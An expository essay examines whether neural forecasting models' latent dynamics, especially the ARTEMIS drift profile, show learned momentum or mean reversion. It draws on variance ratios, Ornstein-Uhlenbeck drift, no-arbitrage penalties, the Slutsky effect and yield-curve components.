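# Can unsupervised latent dynamics be called interpretable? Evidence that a model has learned momentum, mean reversion or other economic structure

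## What it means to say that a model has learned momentum or mean reversion

Machine-learning models that forecast financial markets turn long records of prices and trades into a short list of internal numbers, which they use to compute their forecasts. Researchers who inspect those numbers sometimes report that the model has learned momentum (rises tend to follow rises) or mean reversion (a price that has moved away from its usual level tends to return), although nobody programmed either pattern or labeled it in the data. Economists have tested markets for both patterns for decades, but it is harder to determine whether a model has learned one of them, partly because "learned" and "momentum" can each mean several things.

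### Latent states and latent dynamics

A model compresses its input into a vector of internal numbers called the latent state, or latent representation. The latent dynamics are the rule the model uses to update that state from one time step to the next.

Suppose a small model reads the last 20 daily returns of a share (a return is the percentage change in price over a period) and compresses them into two numbers, called its state. After training, the model updates the state each day by keeping 90% of both old numbers, then adding 10% of the day's return to one and 10% of the day's squared return to the other. The first, the "trend number", is a running average of recent returns. The second, the "volatility number", measures how much the price has been moving. If the trend number is 0.20% and the share falls by 1%, the new value is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.08%. A final step, the readout,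 turns the state into a forecast, say 0.05 times the trend number. In a real network the two numbers are unlabelled. Training adjusts the weights to reduce forecast errors, and anyone who wants to know what the numbers represent has to work it out afterwards.

Some models describe this movement with a stochastic differential equation, which splits each change in the state into a predictable part, the drift, and a random part, the diffusion. Ray (2026), in *ARTEMIS*, built a forecasting model of this type, and the paper's reading of its latent dynamics is a plain example of the inference at issue. An encoder network maps market data to a starting state z. The model then moves z in small steps of length Δt:

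z(next) = z + μ(z, t) Δt + σ(z, t) √Δt ε

Here μ is the drift and σ the diffusion, both neural networks, and ε is a fresh draw of normal random numbers. The forecast is a weighted sum of the final state plus a constant. So μ describes how an internal vector moves, and any link between that motion and price movements depends on the encoder and the weighted sum.

That link can reverse the pattern that the latent dynamics alone suggest. In the small model, if returns are unpredictable and average zero, the trend number loses a tenth of its value per day on average and halves in about 6.6 days, so the state is mean-reverting. But the readout weight is positive, so the model forecasts further rises after rises, which is momentum.

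### Three meanings of "without supervision"

In its weakest sense, "unsupervised" means that nobody labelled the pattern, for example by marking certain days as momentum days. The model was still trained to reduce its error in forecasting some quantity. In a stronger sense, it means self-supervised training, which takes its targets from the data itself, such as the next part or a hidden part of a series, and usually aims to learn a general-purpose representation. Some methods have no forecasting target, such as principal component analysis, which only looks for the combinations of series that vary most.

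A model trained to forecast returns is unsupervised only in the sense that nobody labelled the patterns it learns. It could loosely be called self-supervised, since the next return is also the next part of the series, but that term obscures how directly the training favours learning momentum and mean reversion. Both are relations between past and future returns, so a return forecaster lowers its error by exploiting them. Finding momentum in such a model is therefore less surprising than finding it in one that was not trained to forecast returns. Lim, Zohren and Roberts (2019), in *Enhancing Time Series Momentum Strategies Using Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks in several ways, including to predict the next day's return, scaled by volatility, and to choose positions that maximise the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability). In their simplest neural network, the latent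 state is one hidden layer computed from five days of inputs. The networks were not given the correct trend, but both objectives reward them for finding any trend that persists.

ARTEMIS also has a forecasting target, as well as penalties meant to keep its dynamics economically plausible. Ray tested it on four datasets. The target is an anonymised response variable in the data from the trading firm Jane Street, realised volatility (the size of recent price swings) in two other datasets, and the next hour's temperature in the fourth. Training on volatility or temperature does not directly reward the model for learning momentum in returns. If a latent state shows persistence after such training, it may be the persistence of volatility or of the weather.

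### Momentum and mean reversion as testable properties

If r(t) is the return in period t, momentum from one period to the next means that the autocovariance, Cov(r(t), r(t+1)), is positive. Above-average returns then tend to be followed by above-average returns. Mean reversion means that the autocovariance is negative. Dividing the autocovariance by the variance of returns gives the autocorrelation ρ, which lies between −1 and 1.

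The variance ratio tests the same property by comparing the spread of two-period returns with twice the spread of one-period returns:

VR(2) = Var(r(t) + r(t+1)) / (2 Var(r(t))) = 1 + ρ

The second equality holds because the variance of the sum is 2 Var(r) + 2 Cov(r(t), r(t+1)). An autocorrelation of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1.1, and −0.1 gives 0.9. A price that follows a random walk has uncorrelated changes, so its ratio is exactly 1. Over q periods, the ratio combines the first q − 1 autocorrelations into one number, using weights that decline linearly.

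In *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, Lo and MacKinlay (1988) applied this test to 1,216 weeks of American share returns from 1962 to 1985. For an index that weighted every share equally, VR(2) was 1.30, which implies a weekly autocorrelation of about 30%. For 625 individual shares, the average autocorrelation was −3%, too small to distinguish from zero. One explanation they offer is that all shares have a persistent common component. Company-specific noise hides this component in a single share but averages out in the index. Stale prices of rarely traded shares account for only part of the index's autocorrelation. Lo and MacKinlay calculate that even if half of all shares failed to trade on a given day, the index would show an autocorrelation of only 17%. Anyone claiming that a model has learned momentum therefore has to specify the asset.

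For a quantity that moves continuously, the standard model of mean reversion is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process:

dx = k(m − x) dt + s dW

Here m is the typical level of x, k is the strength of the pull towards it, s is the size of the random shocks, and dW is a small random increment. The drift, k(m − x), is a straight line in x that slopes downwards and crosses zero at m. The expected gap between x and m shrinks as e^(−kt), so its half-life is ln 2 / k, or 6.9 days when k = 0.1 per day.

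Even a clear pull of this kind barely shows up in returns. For k = 0.1, the autocorrelation of successive daily changes is about −0.05, and VR(2) is about 0.95. Slower reversion is even harder to see. Poterba and Summers (1988), in *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices*, simulated 60 years of monthly prices as a random walk plus a temporary component that kept 98% of its value each month, a half-life of 2.9 years. When the temporary component supplied three quarters of the variance of returns, the average monthly autocorrelation was −0.007. Even the best of their variance-ratio tests missed the reversion in 81% of the simulated histories. This makes it difficult to check a network against the market at long horizons, where the market's own behaviour is uncertain.

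Momentum and mean reversion can also look alike over a short window. One of the four datasets Ray used is a synthetic market crash, whose price follows an equation of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck form fitted to about a week of real crash data. To produce a steeper and more persistent downward trend, Ray multiplied the pull k by 1.5, which shortens the half-life by a third, and raised the long-term level. The price reverts to a mean by construction, but while it is far above that mean it tends to fall step after step, so a model given 20 observations at a time could reasonably treat the fall as a trend.

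### Winners against losers, and the role of the horizon

In finance, "momentum" refers to two effects. In cross-sectional momentum, past winners go on to beat past losers, even if both fall. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993), in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, ranked American shares each month by their returns over the past 3 to 12 months, bought the top tenth, sold the bottom tenth, and held the positions for 3 to 12 months. Between 1965 and 1989 the most successful version, with a 12-month ranking and a 3-month holding period, earned 1.31% a month. Time-series momentum compares an asset only with its own past. Moskowitz, Ooi and Pedersen (2012), in *Time series momentum*, reported it in 58 futures and forward contracts on share indexes, currencies, commodities and bonds.

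Cross-sectional profits can arise without any autocovariance. Jegadeesh and Titman show that they can come from persistence in a factor common to all shares, from persistence in each share's own component, or from lasting differences in average return, since a share with a high average return will tend to be a winner in period after period. *Time-series momentum: Is it there?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument about the time-series version. It tests 55 of the same assets individually and finds that the past year's return significantly predicted the next month's in only eight, even at the lenient 10% level. A rule that bought every asset with a positive historical average return, and so needed no predictability, earned almost the same as the momentum rule. In simulations, the two rules also perform alike when a weak momentum effect does exist, so the comparison doesn't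 rule out such an effect, but it does mean that profits alone don't show that a trend-following model has found momentum.

The sign of the effect also changes with the horizon. Jegadeesh and Titman left a week's gap between ranking and buying in half of their tests because earlier studies by Jegadeesh and by Lehmann had found reversals over a week or a month. Their portfolio based on six-month returns gained 9.5% in the year after it was formed, then lost more than half of that over the following two years. Safari and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Trends and Reversion in Financial Markets on Time Scales from Minutes to Decades*, found a similar sequence in a much wider set of markets, but the sign changed at different horizons.

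| Horizon | Assets | What tends to follow a rise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to a few hours | Futures | Reversal | Safari and Schmidhuber |
| One week | Equal-weighted share index | Further rise | Lo and MacKinlay |
| One week to one month | Individual shares | Reversal relative to other shares | Earlier studies cited by Jegadeesh and Titman |
| 3 to 12 months | Individual shares | Further gain relative to other shares | Jegadeesh and Titman |
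| 1 to 12 months | Futures and forwards | Further rise, later reversed in part | Moskowitz and colleagues |
| 3 to 5 years | Individual shares | Reversal relative to other shares | De Bondt and Thaler, cited by Jegadeesh and Titman |
| Several years | National share indexes | Reversal, with wide uncertainty | Poterba and Summers |

Whether a trend continues or reverses also depends on its strength. Safari and Schmidhuber model the next day's return as a + bφ + cφ³, where φ is the strength of the current trend relative to noise. In 30 years of daily data, b is positive and c is negative, so weak trends continue and strong ones reverse. By their estimates, the predicted effect changes sign when φ passes about 1.4. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar, 2022) finds the same pattern in monthly returns on shares around the world, with momentum after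 most past returns and reversal after extreme ones. Safari and Schmidhuber's equation explains only about 0.013% of the variance of next-day returns on a single time scale, so a network that has learned a daily trend effect of this kind has found a very small signal in a lot of noise.

### Present, used, identical

Even when the asset, horizon and type of momentum are settled, saying that a model has learned momentum can mean three things, each harder to establish than the one before.

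In the weakest sense, a model has learned momentum if someone could work out, say, the share's return over the past month from its latent state. That return is little more than the sum of the inputs, and many ways of compressing 20 returns will keep some trace of it. Huang, Jia and Zhou (2024), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, mention momentum as an example of a summary statistic of past prices that a modeller can add to the state by hand. A state can contain the past return without containing any information about what usually follows it, which is what momentum describes.

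A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. If we set the readout weight on the trend number to zero, we can still read the number as easily as before, but the forecast no longer responds to it. For momentum, the response must also have the right sign. With a weight of −0.05 instead of 0.05, the model would use the same latent number to forecast reversal.

The strongest claim is that the latent variable is identical to the pattern rather than merely correlated with it. Share prices have often fallen in volatile periods, so over a typical history trend will tend to be low when volatility is high. A model that forecasts poor returns whenever volatility is high would then behave much like a trend-following model on most days of its training data. The two models can be told apart only on days when trend and volatility depart from this usual relationship, and volatility is only one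 of many variables that could be mistaken for trend.

A trend-following model and a volatility-driven one may have almost the same past record but disagree on most days of a new market regime. If the market slides slowly downwards in calm trading, for example, the trend-following model forecasts further losses and the volatility-driven one does not. Someone who relies on a model also needs to know which change in the market would undermine it. Safari and Schmidhuber report that the persistence of trends has faded over the decades, and a straight-line extrapolation has it reaching zero somewhere between 2010 and 2030. If the forecasts rest on momentum, they should weaken as it fades, and the user can watch the autocorrelation of returns for warning. If they rest on volatility, that autocorrelation may hold steady while the forecasts fail. If momentum is present in the latent state but the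 forecasts don't use it, watching it gives no warning that they will fail.

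## Inferring a pattern from the shape of a curve: the ARTEMIS drift profile

The claim that ARTEMIS learned momentum and mean reversion rests mainly on one plot. Ray measured how strongly the drift pushes the latent state at each point of an input window, found that the push peaks near the middle, and interpreted this peak as momentum giving way to mean reversion. This is a profile-shape argument, which means inferring what a model has learned from the shape of a plotted internal quantity. To judge it, we need to know how the model produces the drift.

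### From market data to a forecast

ARTEMIS first passes a window of market data through an encoder called a Laplace neural operator. At each time t in the window, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the inputs so far and adds a term that depends only on the clock:

z(t) = ∫ κ(t − s) x(s) ds + b(t)

The integral runs from the start of the window to t, and x(s) is the vector of market features at time s. The weighting function κ is a sum of decaying exponentials, and training sets their sizes and decay rates. A small network computes b(t) from sines and cosines of t.

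The stochastic differential equation then moves the state forward step by step from z(0), the encoder's state at the start of the window. The drift and diffusion networks both take the current state and another set of sines and cosines of t as inputs. The drift network has one hidden layer.

Training minimises a sum of four terms. The forecast loss measures the error of the final forecast. The consistency loss measures the gap, at every step, between the simulated path and the path that the encoder computed. The market-price-of-risk penalty applies when the drift is too large relative to the diffusion, specifically when the squared length of σ⁻¹μ exceeds a threshold. For daily data, Ray suggests a threshold equivalent to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 32, far above what real strategies earn. The Feynman-Kac penalty is meant to exclude arbitrage, or riskless profit.

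### The plot and its reading

Ray computed the norm (length) of the drift vector, ‖μ(z, t)‖, for 256 windows from the synthetic crash. The plot shows its average at each time from 0 (the start of the window) to 1 (the end). The curve rises to a peak near the middle and then falls. Its vertical axis runs from about 2.65 to 2.95, so the curve varies by at most about 11% of its typical level. A second curve, the norm of the diffusion, rises throughout the window on an axis from about 4.60 to 4.95.

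According to the caption, the drift curve reflects "momentum followed by mean-reversion dynamics", and the economic penalties produced both curves without supervision. The norm measures only speed, so it can show that the state sped up and then slowed down, but not that it turned back. The caption's reading still has some intuitive appeal, since momentum suggests a state that gathers speed and mean reversion suggests one that loses it.

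It is also unclear what the state was moving towards. Ray lists the target for this dataset as realised volatility, but elsewhere describes the task as classification, and another plot compares predictions with actual price returns. If the target was volatility, a state that keeps moving in one direction could mean that the model predicts that volatility will keep rising, whether the price goes up or down.

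### A norm has no sign

Let u be the unit vector in the direction the latent state has just moved, and let a(t) be any positive curve that peaks mid-window. A drift of +a(t)u pushes the state further in that direction, while a drift of −a(t)u pushes it back. Both have norm a(t), so they produce the same plot. A drift of norm a(t) at right angles to u would also produce that plot while doing neither.

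A switch from momentum to mean reversion also doesn't have to produce a peak in the drift norm. If the state is a single number, a continuous drift has to pass through zero to reverse direction, so its norm would fall to zero at the switch, whereas Ray found a peak there. With two or more dimensions, the drift can turn around without shrinking. For example, the vector (cos πt, sin πt) points forward at t = 0, sideways at t = 0.5 and backward at t = 1, and its norm is 1 throughout. ARTEMIS has a 64-dimensional latent state, so a switch is compatible with a peak, a dip or a flat line.

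Averaging hides more of the direction because the plot averages the norms of the drift vectors rather than the vectors themselves. If half the windows had a drift that pushed the price up and half had an equally strong drift that pushed it down, the average drift would be zero, but the average norm would be the same as if every drift pushed the price the same way.

A second plot in the paper, unlike the first, shows the direction of the drift. It uses a field of arrows at three times in the window, projected onto the two directions in which the latent states vary most. At t = 0.1, most arrows point inwards, which Ray describes as mean-reverting. By t = 0.9, the field has rotated. This fits badly with the reading of the first plot, in which momentum comes first and mean reversion second.

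The two readings could be reconciled if "mean-reverting" refers to the latent state and "momentum" to prices. But then the arrows would be little evidence of how prices behave. For example, the trend number in the two-number model described earlier decays towards zero, yet the model's forecasts still extrapolate recent returns. The field also covers only two of the 64 dimensions. Ray computed the arrows on a grid, holding the other 62 dimensions at their averages, so some arrows may describe states the model never reaches.

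### Position in a window is not time in the market

The horizontal axis of the drift profile measures position in the window. Suppose a 100-step window slides one step at a time along a price history. Each time step first appears at the end of a window, then moves one place earlier in each successive window until it reaches the start. Across all the windows, every position therefore contains almost the same set of time steps. If the strength of the drift depended only on what the market was doing, the profile averaged over those windows would be nearly flat.

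Ray does not describe how the crash data was cut into windows, but the sample counts suggest sliding windows. The training, validation and test sets contain 24,891, 9,891 and 4,891 windows. Sliding a 100-step window along 25,000, 10,000 and 5,000 observations, with a target ten steps ahead, gives exactly these counts. The paper's table of datasets lists a window length of 20, but the caption of the drift profile refers to a 100-step window. With 100 steps, the first and last positions in the window would share 98% of their market moments across the test set.

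The 256 plotted windows are a small part of the test set. Drawing them at random would add noise to the curve but no systematic shape. If they were consecutive, a slow change in the market could bend the curve, but the bend would describe only that episode. Ray's reading of the diffusion curve has the same problem. The caption compares the curve's rise with the high volatility just before a change of regime, but a sliding window can end at any point, whether or not a change of regime follows.

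A shape that survives the averaging is more likely to come from something that happens in every window. One candidate is the encoder's start-up. Suppose the market features never change. The encoder still begins each window with an empty sum and fills it as t increases, so its state moves, at a speed of

dz/dt = κ(t) x + b′(t)

If we set aside the clock term b′(t) and use κ(t) = e^(−t) − e^(−3.5t), with time measured in window lengths, a constant input of 1 gives a speed that starts at zero, peaks at 0.43 halfway through the window and falls to 0.34 by the end. This peak appears even though nothing has happened in the market. The consistency loss pulls the simulated path towards the encoder's path, so it favours a drift with the same shape.

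*Physics-Informed Laplace Neural Operator for Solving Partial Differential Equations* (2026) gives the general formula, which splits the response of each such layer into a steady part that oscillates at the frequencies of the input and a transient made of exponentials. *WLNO* (2026), which builds on the same operator, treats the ability to represent transients as an advantage over operators that produce only the steady part. That makes sense for a physical system that starts at time zero, such as a beam that someone has just struck. But a market was trading before the window began, so in ARTEMIS the transient partly reflects where the window was cut.

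The other possible explanation for the hump is the time input. The drift network receives sines and cosines of t directly, with frequencies that training can adjust. A sine wave that completes half a cycle per window peaks at the window's midpoint, so the network can produce a hump whatever the market data looks like.

The published equations make the clock even more important. The encoder weights only past inputs, and at t = 0 there are none, so z(0) = b(0) for every window. The simulation starts from z(0) and receives no further data. Taken literally, the equations imply that windows differ only in their random shocks and that the forecasts don't depend on the input data. The code must differ from these equations, because ARTEMIS's temperature forecasts have a rank correlation of 0.904 with the outcomes. Until we know how the data enters the simulation, we can't tell how much of the profile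 comes from the data and how much from the clock.

Even the forecast loss barely constrains the timing of the drift, because it depends only on the final state. A steady drift and one concentrated in the middle of the window can produce the same final state. *Gaussian Flow Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in another method of training latent stochastic differential equations, where many drifts are compatible with the same distribution of states at each moment.

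### The price equation behind the test data

The crash dataset is synthetic, so it is possible to ask what a correct drift would look like. Its price follows the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck equation, also called the Vasicek process, with a pull of strength k towards a long-term level m. This equation has no momentum term. If the price starts at a distance d above m, its expected drift is −k d e^(−kt), which shrinks steadily from the first step. A quantity closer to the plotted norm is the average squared drift:

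k² [v + (d² − v) e^(−2kt)]

Here v is the variance of the price once the process has settled down. This expression falls throughout the window if the price starts far from m and rises throughout if it starts close, so it never peaks mid-window. Ray reports no comparison between the learned drift and this equation.

Such a comparison would also have checked the generator. To make the crash steeper, Ray multiplied k by 1.5 and m by 1.2. For an ordinary positive price level, raising m works against the fall. The initial downward pull becomes stronger only if the price starts above 1.6 times the original m, and if it starts below 1.2 times the original m, the price now tends to rise. The change does steepen the fall if m is negative, as it could be if Ray measured prices relative to the starting price. The sign of the true drift therefore depends on the starting price and how prices were measured,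 which a plot of norms can't show.

In addition to the price equation, Ray used a volatility model with independent shocks to generate returns. In that model, past returns do not help predict the direction of the next one. Most of the 85 features are real order-book data from the crash week with added noise, and the generator then stretches and compresses time at random. Real momentum could have survived in those features, and ARTEMIS could have learned it. But nobody specified that momentum in advance, so someone would have to measure it in the data before claiming that the model had recovered it.

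Molavipour, Javid and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Neural SDEs for Financial Time-Series Generation*, ran the kind of check that is missing here. They simulated 1,000 observations from a Vasicek process with k = 0.03, m = 1.5 and random shocks of size 0.2, and trained neural networks to learn its drift and diffusion. They plotted the signed learned drift against the value of the series. The learned curve closely matched the true drift, which is a downward-sloping straight line that crosses zero at 1.5.

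They also checked the residuals. If the learned drift and diffusion are right, subtracting the drift from each change and dividing by the diffusion should leave independent draws from a normal distribution. Standard tests showed no significant departure from normality and no significant autocorrelation over ten lags. Their task was easier than interpreting ARTEMIS because their equation acted directly on the observed series, with no encoder in between, so the drift was already in the units of the data.

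### What the no-arbitrage penalty rules out

Ray credits the economic penalties with making the latent dynamics interpretable. If the penalties allowed only economically sensible dynamics, an ambiguous curve would be more credible as a sign of momentum or mean reversion. Only the Feynman-Kac penalty could add that credibility, because the market-price-of-risk penalty depends on the squared length of σ⁻¹μ, which stays the same if every drift is reversed.

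This penalty uses an extra network, V(z, t), which stands for the price of some financial contract as a function of the latent state. With the interest rate set to zero, it penalises the square of

R = ∂V/∂t + μ·∇V + ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²V)

R is the expected rate at which V changes as the state moves. If R is zero, the contract has no predictable gain or loss. But training adjusts V as well as the dynamics, so it can reduce the penalty by fitting V to whatever drift and diffusion the model already has.

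Such a V exists for practically any dynamics. Choose any payoff g that depends on the state at the end of the window, time T, and define V as its expected value given the current state:

V(z, t) = E[g(z_T) | z_t = z]

An expectation that uses all the available information has no predictable revisions. If we expected tomorrow's estimate to be higher, today's estimate would be too low. V's expected rate of change is therefore zero, and R = 0. The argument requires the drift and diffusion to be regular enough for this expectation to solve the equation. *Martingales versus PDEs in finance* (Heath and Schweizer, 2016) gives sufficient conditions that can be checked in practical examples.

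A one-dimensional case makes this concrete. Let the drift be k(m − z) and let the contract pay the final value of z. Then

V = m + (z − m) e^(−k(T − t))

and R is exactly zero. If k is positive, the state returns to m. If k is negative, it runs away from m, and the same formula still gives R = 0. The penalty is zero for mean reversion and zero for its opposite.

A constant V is an even simpler solution, because all its derivatives are zero and so is R. This is a well-known problem with physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation by minimising a residual like R. *Learning in Sinusoidal Spaces with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a constant output satisfies many classical equations, and that very wide networks start training with a nearly constant output. *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021) describes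 the usual setup, which also specifies values at the boundary. A low loss can mislead even with boundary conditions. In one example from *A hands-on introduction to Physics-Informed Neural Networks for solving partial differential equations* (2024), these conditions fixed only slopes, and the network converged to an answer that was wrong by a constant 3.47.

The appendix on ARTEMIS mentions a boundary condition, V(z, T) = Φ(z), where Φ is the contract's payoff, but Ray leaves it out of the loss that the model minimises. Adding it would rule out a constant V unless the payoff were constant too. It still wouldn't restrict the dynamics, because under any dynamics the expected value of Φ satisfies both the equation and the boundary condition. The dynamics would be restricted only if V also had to match something observed before T, such as the contract's market price.

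Ray notes in the appendix that real-world drift includes a reward for bearing risk, so R need not be zero in an arbitrage-free market, and concedes that the penalty is "not sufficient for full no-arbitrage". In the main text, however, Ray claims that the penalty makes any differentiable function of the state satisfy the no-arbitrage condition. That can't be right for a state with nonzero drift. If V is the first coordinate of the state, R is the first component of the drift. Requiring R = 0 for every coordinate would therefore set the whole drift to zero, but its plotted norm is about 2.8.

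In *Arbitrage-Free Neural-SDE Market Models*, Cohen, Reisinger and Wang (2023) impose a constraint that does restrict the dynamics. They model the prices of traded options, work out which combinations of prices would allow an immediate riskless profit, and constrain the drift and diffusion so that the model can't move into those combinations. Because the latent factors correspond to observed prices, a drift can violate the constraint.

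Ray's penalty may still affect what the model learns. V and the drift train together, and the penalty can change which of many possible solutions they reach. In Ray's ablation tests, removing the penalty changed the results considerably. But that doesn't make the solution economic, because even a perfect no-arbitrage condition would allow both momentum and mean reversion. Either can be part of investors' reward for bearing risk. To link the drift profile to the penalties, Ray would need to plot the same profile for a model trained without them. The ablation study included such a model, but the paper shows the profile only for the full model.

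### A statistic with a sign

The profile shows that the trained drift has not collapsed to zero and that its average strength varies slightly with position in the window. Together with the diffusion curve, it suggests that random shocks dominate the latent motion. If the simulation runs from time 0 to 1, as the plot's axis does, the drift can move the state by no more than about 3 units over a window, while the shocks typically move it by nearly 5.

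To test for momentum or mean reversion, we need to know whether the drift continues or reverses the movement that came before it, measured in price. Suppose c·z + d is a linear map from the latent state to the price. *SING* (2025) describes latent models that learn a map of this kind from latent to observed space. ARTEMIS's own readout gives only its forecast target, so someone would have to fit a price map separately and check it on new data. The statistic is then the slope from regressing the drift in price on the price change over the previous h steps:

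slope(h) = Cov(c·μ(z_t, t), c·(z_t − z_(t−h))) / Var(c·(z_t − z_(t−h)))

A positive slope means larger rises come with a stronger upward drift, as momentum requires, while a negative slope means the drift tends to undo those rises. Reversing the drift would change the sign of the slope but not the norm of the drift.

The covariance should be computed across windows at a fixed position. This subtracts whatever the windows share there, including any common start-up effect, clock signal or fall in a crash. Without this subtraction, a falling price and a downward drift would multiply to give a positive number in every window, even if the price were simply returning to its long-term level.

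For an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process that has settled down, the correct slope is −k/2 for every h, because the covariance is −kv(1 − e^(−kh)) and the variance of the price change is 2v(1 − e^(−kh)). For the series that Molavipour and colleagues simulated, the slope is −0.015 per step. For the crash price, once settled, it would be −0.75 times the speed of reversion that Ray originally fitted, because the generator multiplied that speed by 1.5.

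As a baseline, the same calculation is needed for many untrained networks of the same architecture, each with random weights and its own fitted price map. The encoder's exponential weights reduce the influence of old inputs, so its states may tend to drift back even before training. A negative slope in the trained model is evidence of learning only if it falls outside the range of slopes from the untrained networks. A slope that is positive early in the window and negative later would support Ray's reading if the untrained networks don't reproduce the change of sign.

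## Curve shapes that simpler causes can produce

A hump like the one in the ARTEMIS drift profile can come from a model's clock or start-up rather than from the market. Adding, averaging and ordering data can also create smooth waves, trends and reversals, which people tend to explain as if each had its own cause. Economists have known about this since the 1920s, and bond researchers and neuroscientists have argued over how much it distorts their findings.

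### Waves and trends from random numbers

In *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, Slutzky (1937) took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery and replaced each digit with the sum of ten consecutive digits. He plotted part of the result next to an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two curves look much alike. He then summed the series a second time and measured how long each rise or fall lasted. The standard deviation of these lengths was 48.6% of their average, close to the 47.0% for the lengths of 93 real business cycles in 12 countries.

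The waves appear because neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, which gives them a correlation of 0.9 even though the digits are independent. Economists now call this the Slutsky effect, using another spelling of his name. Slutzky suggested that the economy itself adds up random causes, just as a harvest depends on many days of rain, so business cycles can be real without having a cyclical cause. But if a model does the adding, the waves may exist only inside it.

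After one round of summing, the series has waves but very little momentum. Each step adds one new digit and drops the oldest, so successive changes have no digits in common and their correlation is zero. After the second round, the correlation between successive changes is 0.85. For changes k steps apart, it is 1 − 3k/20 up to k = 10, where it reaches −0.5, and then it rises back to zero at k = 20. Changes up to six steps apart therefore tend to have the same sign, and changes 7 to 19 steps apart tend to have opposite signs. The series shows momentum followed by mean reversion, even though it is made entirely from lottery digits. A neural network that averages its recent inputs in one layer and averages the result again in the next can produce the same pattern in its latent state.

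Adding up random numbers can create apparent trends. In 1959 the statistician Harry Roberts used random numbers as the weekly changes in an imaginary share index and summed them over a year. The resulting chart looked like a real one of the Dow Jones Industrial Average and included a "head and shoulders", a three-peaked shape that chart readers take as a sign of a coming fall. Plotting the weekly changes instead of the levels makes the patterns disappear.

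Arditti and McCollough tried a similar comparison on professionals in *Can Analysts Distinguish Between Real and Randomly Generated Stock Prices* (1978). For each of five well-known shares, they showed investment analysts one chart of actual prices and two of random series, and asked them to pick the real one without telling them the company or the period. The analysts could not do so consistently. In *Foundations of Technical Analysis* (2000), Lo, Mamaysky and Wang identify this kind of subjectivity as one of the main obstacles to studying chart patterns scientifically, and they define the patterns with algorithms so that they can be tested statistically.

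### Level, slope and curvature in bond yields

Bond researchers have debated this in the most detail. A yield curve shows the interest rate on bonds of each maturity, from a few months to many years. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of these rates that varies most, then the one that varies most among combinations uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Litterman and Scheinkman found in 1991 that a few components explain most of the variance of US Treasury rates, according to Forzani and Tolmasky's *On the level-slope-curvature effect in yield curves and eventual total positivity*. The first component has similar weights at all maturities, so it moves the whole curve up or down. The second moves the two ends in opposite directions, and the third moves the middle one way and both ends the other. Researchers call them level, slope and curvature, and often treat them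 as the three forces that drive interest rates.

A small example shows how easily these shapes arise. Suppose that short, medium and long yields have equal variances. Neighbouring maturities have a correlation of 0.9, and the short and long yields have a correlation of 0.81. The components are then:

| Usual name | Weight on short | Weight on medium | Weight on long | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
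| Level | 1 | 1.03 | 1 | 91.4% |
| Slope | 1 | 0 | −1 | 6.3% |
| Curvature | 1 | −1.93 | 1 | 2.3% |

These weights are the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix, so multiplying them by the matrix only rescales them. For (1, 0, −1), the three rows of the matrix give 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and −0.19. The scale factor is 0.19, which is 6.3% of the total variance of 3. By symmetry, the other two eigenvectors have the form (1, a, 1), where a solves a² + 0.9a − 2 = 0, so a is 1.03 or −1.93.

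This example produces slope and curvature shapes without a separate force for either. The correlation of 0.81 between the short and long yields is 0.9 × 0.9, which arises if the medium yield is 0.9 times the short yield plus independent noise, and the long yield is 0.9 times the medium yield plus independent noise. The shapes also depend on listing the maturities in order. If they are listed as medium, short, long, the same third component has weights (−1.93, 1, 1), which no longer look like curvature.

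Lord and Pelsser (2005), in *Level-Slope-Curvature*, worked out when such shapes must appear. They define the shapes by how often the weights change sign along the curve, which is never for level, once for slope and twice for curvature. If all correlations are positive, the weights of the first component all have the same sign. Every later component must be at right angles to the first, so its weights must change sign. Lord and Pelsser show that the full pattern is guaranteed if the correlation between each pair of neighbouring maturities lies between 0 and 1, and the correlation between any two maturities is the product of the neighbouring correlations between them, as in the example.

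They also prove that the pattern appears when yields are averages of unrelated rates. The ten-year yield is, in effect, the average of ten one-year forward rates, the rates markets set today for borrowing in each of the next ten years. The five-year yield is the average of the first five. If the forward rates are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the n-year yield and a longer m-year yield is √(n/m), or 0.71 for five and ten years. This correlation comes entirely from the forward rates that the two averages share, as it came from the shared draws in the lottery sums.

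Ordering doesn't always produce curvature, though. Lord and Pelsser generated 10,000 random correlation matrices for five maturities, all with the ordering typical of yields. In this ordering, correlations fall with distance and are higher between neighbouring long maturities than between neighbouring short ones. Every matrix produced a slope component, but 35% had no curvature component. They conjecture that such ordering always produces level and slope. Their theorems also don't explain the curvature they found in Bundesbank data from 1980 to 2004. A slope component in ordered data is therefore weak evidence of a separate economic force, while a curvature component gives slightly more information about the particular correlations.

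The high share of variance that three components explain is also weak evidence that only three forces drive the market. In *Deconstructing the Yield Curve*, Crump and Gospodinov (2019) calculated the components of bond prices for 40 maturities, assuming that all 40 forward rates were independent. By their formula, the first three components explain 81%, 9% and 3% of the variance, even though 40 independent forces drive the prices.

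Another of their examples is less convincing as evidence that a single driving force, the short-term rate, can also produce all three shapes. Under the stated assumptions, every forward rate would be a constant plus a fixed multiple of the short-term rate, so one component would explain all the variation. But the matrix they analyse has correlations that fade with the distance between maturities, which requires more than one source of randomness.

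*On the Factor Structure of Bond Returns* (Crump and Gospodinov, 2022) makes the safer claim that standard methods tend to suggest fewer factors than exist. A bond's excess return (its return above the short-term rate) is a sum of "difference returns", each the return on one maturity minus the return on the next shorter one. Excess returns at different maturities therefore share many of the same terms, while difference returns don't. The paper's supplement tests the effect of removing this overlap from real data, using quarterly prices from 1989 to 2020 for STRIPS (single payments from US Treasury bonds that investors trade separately).

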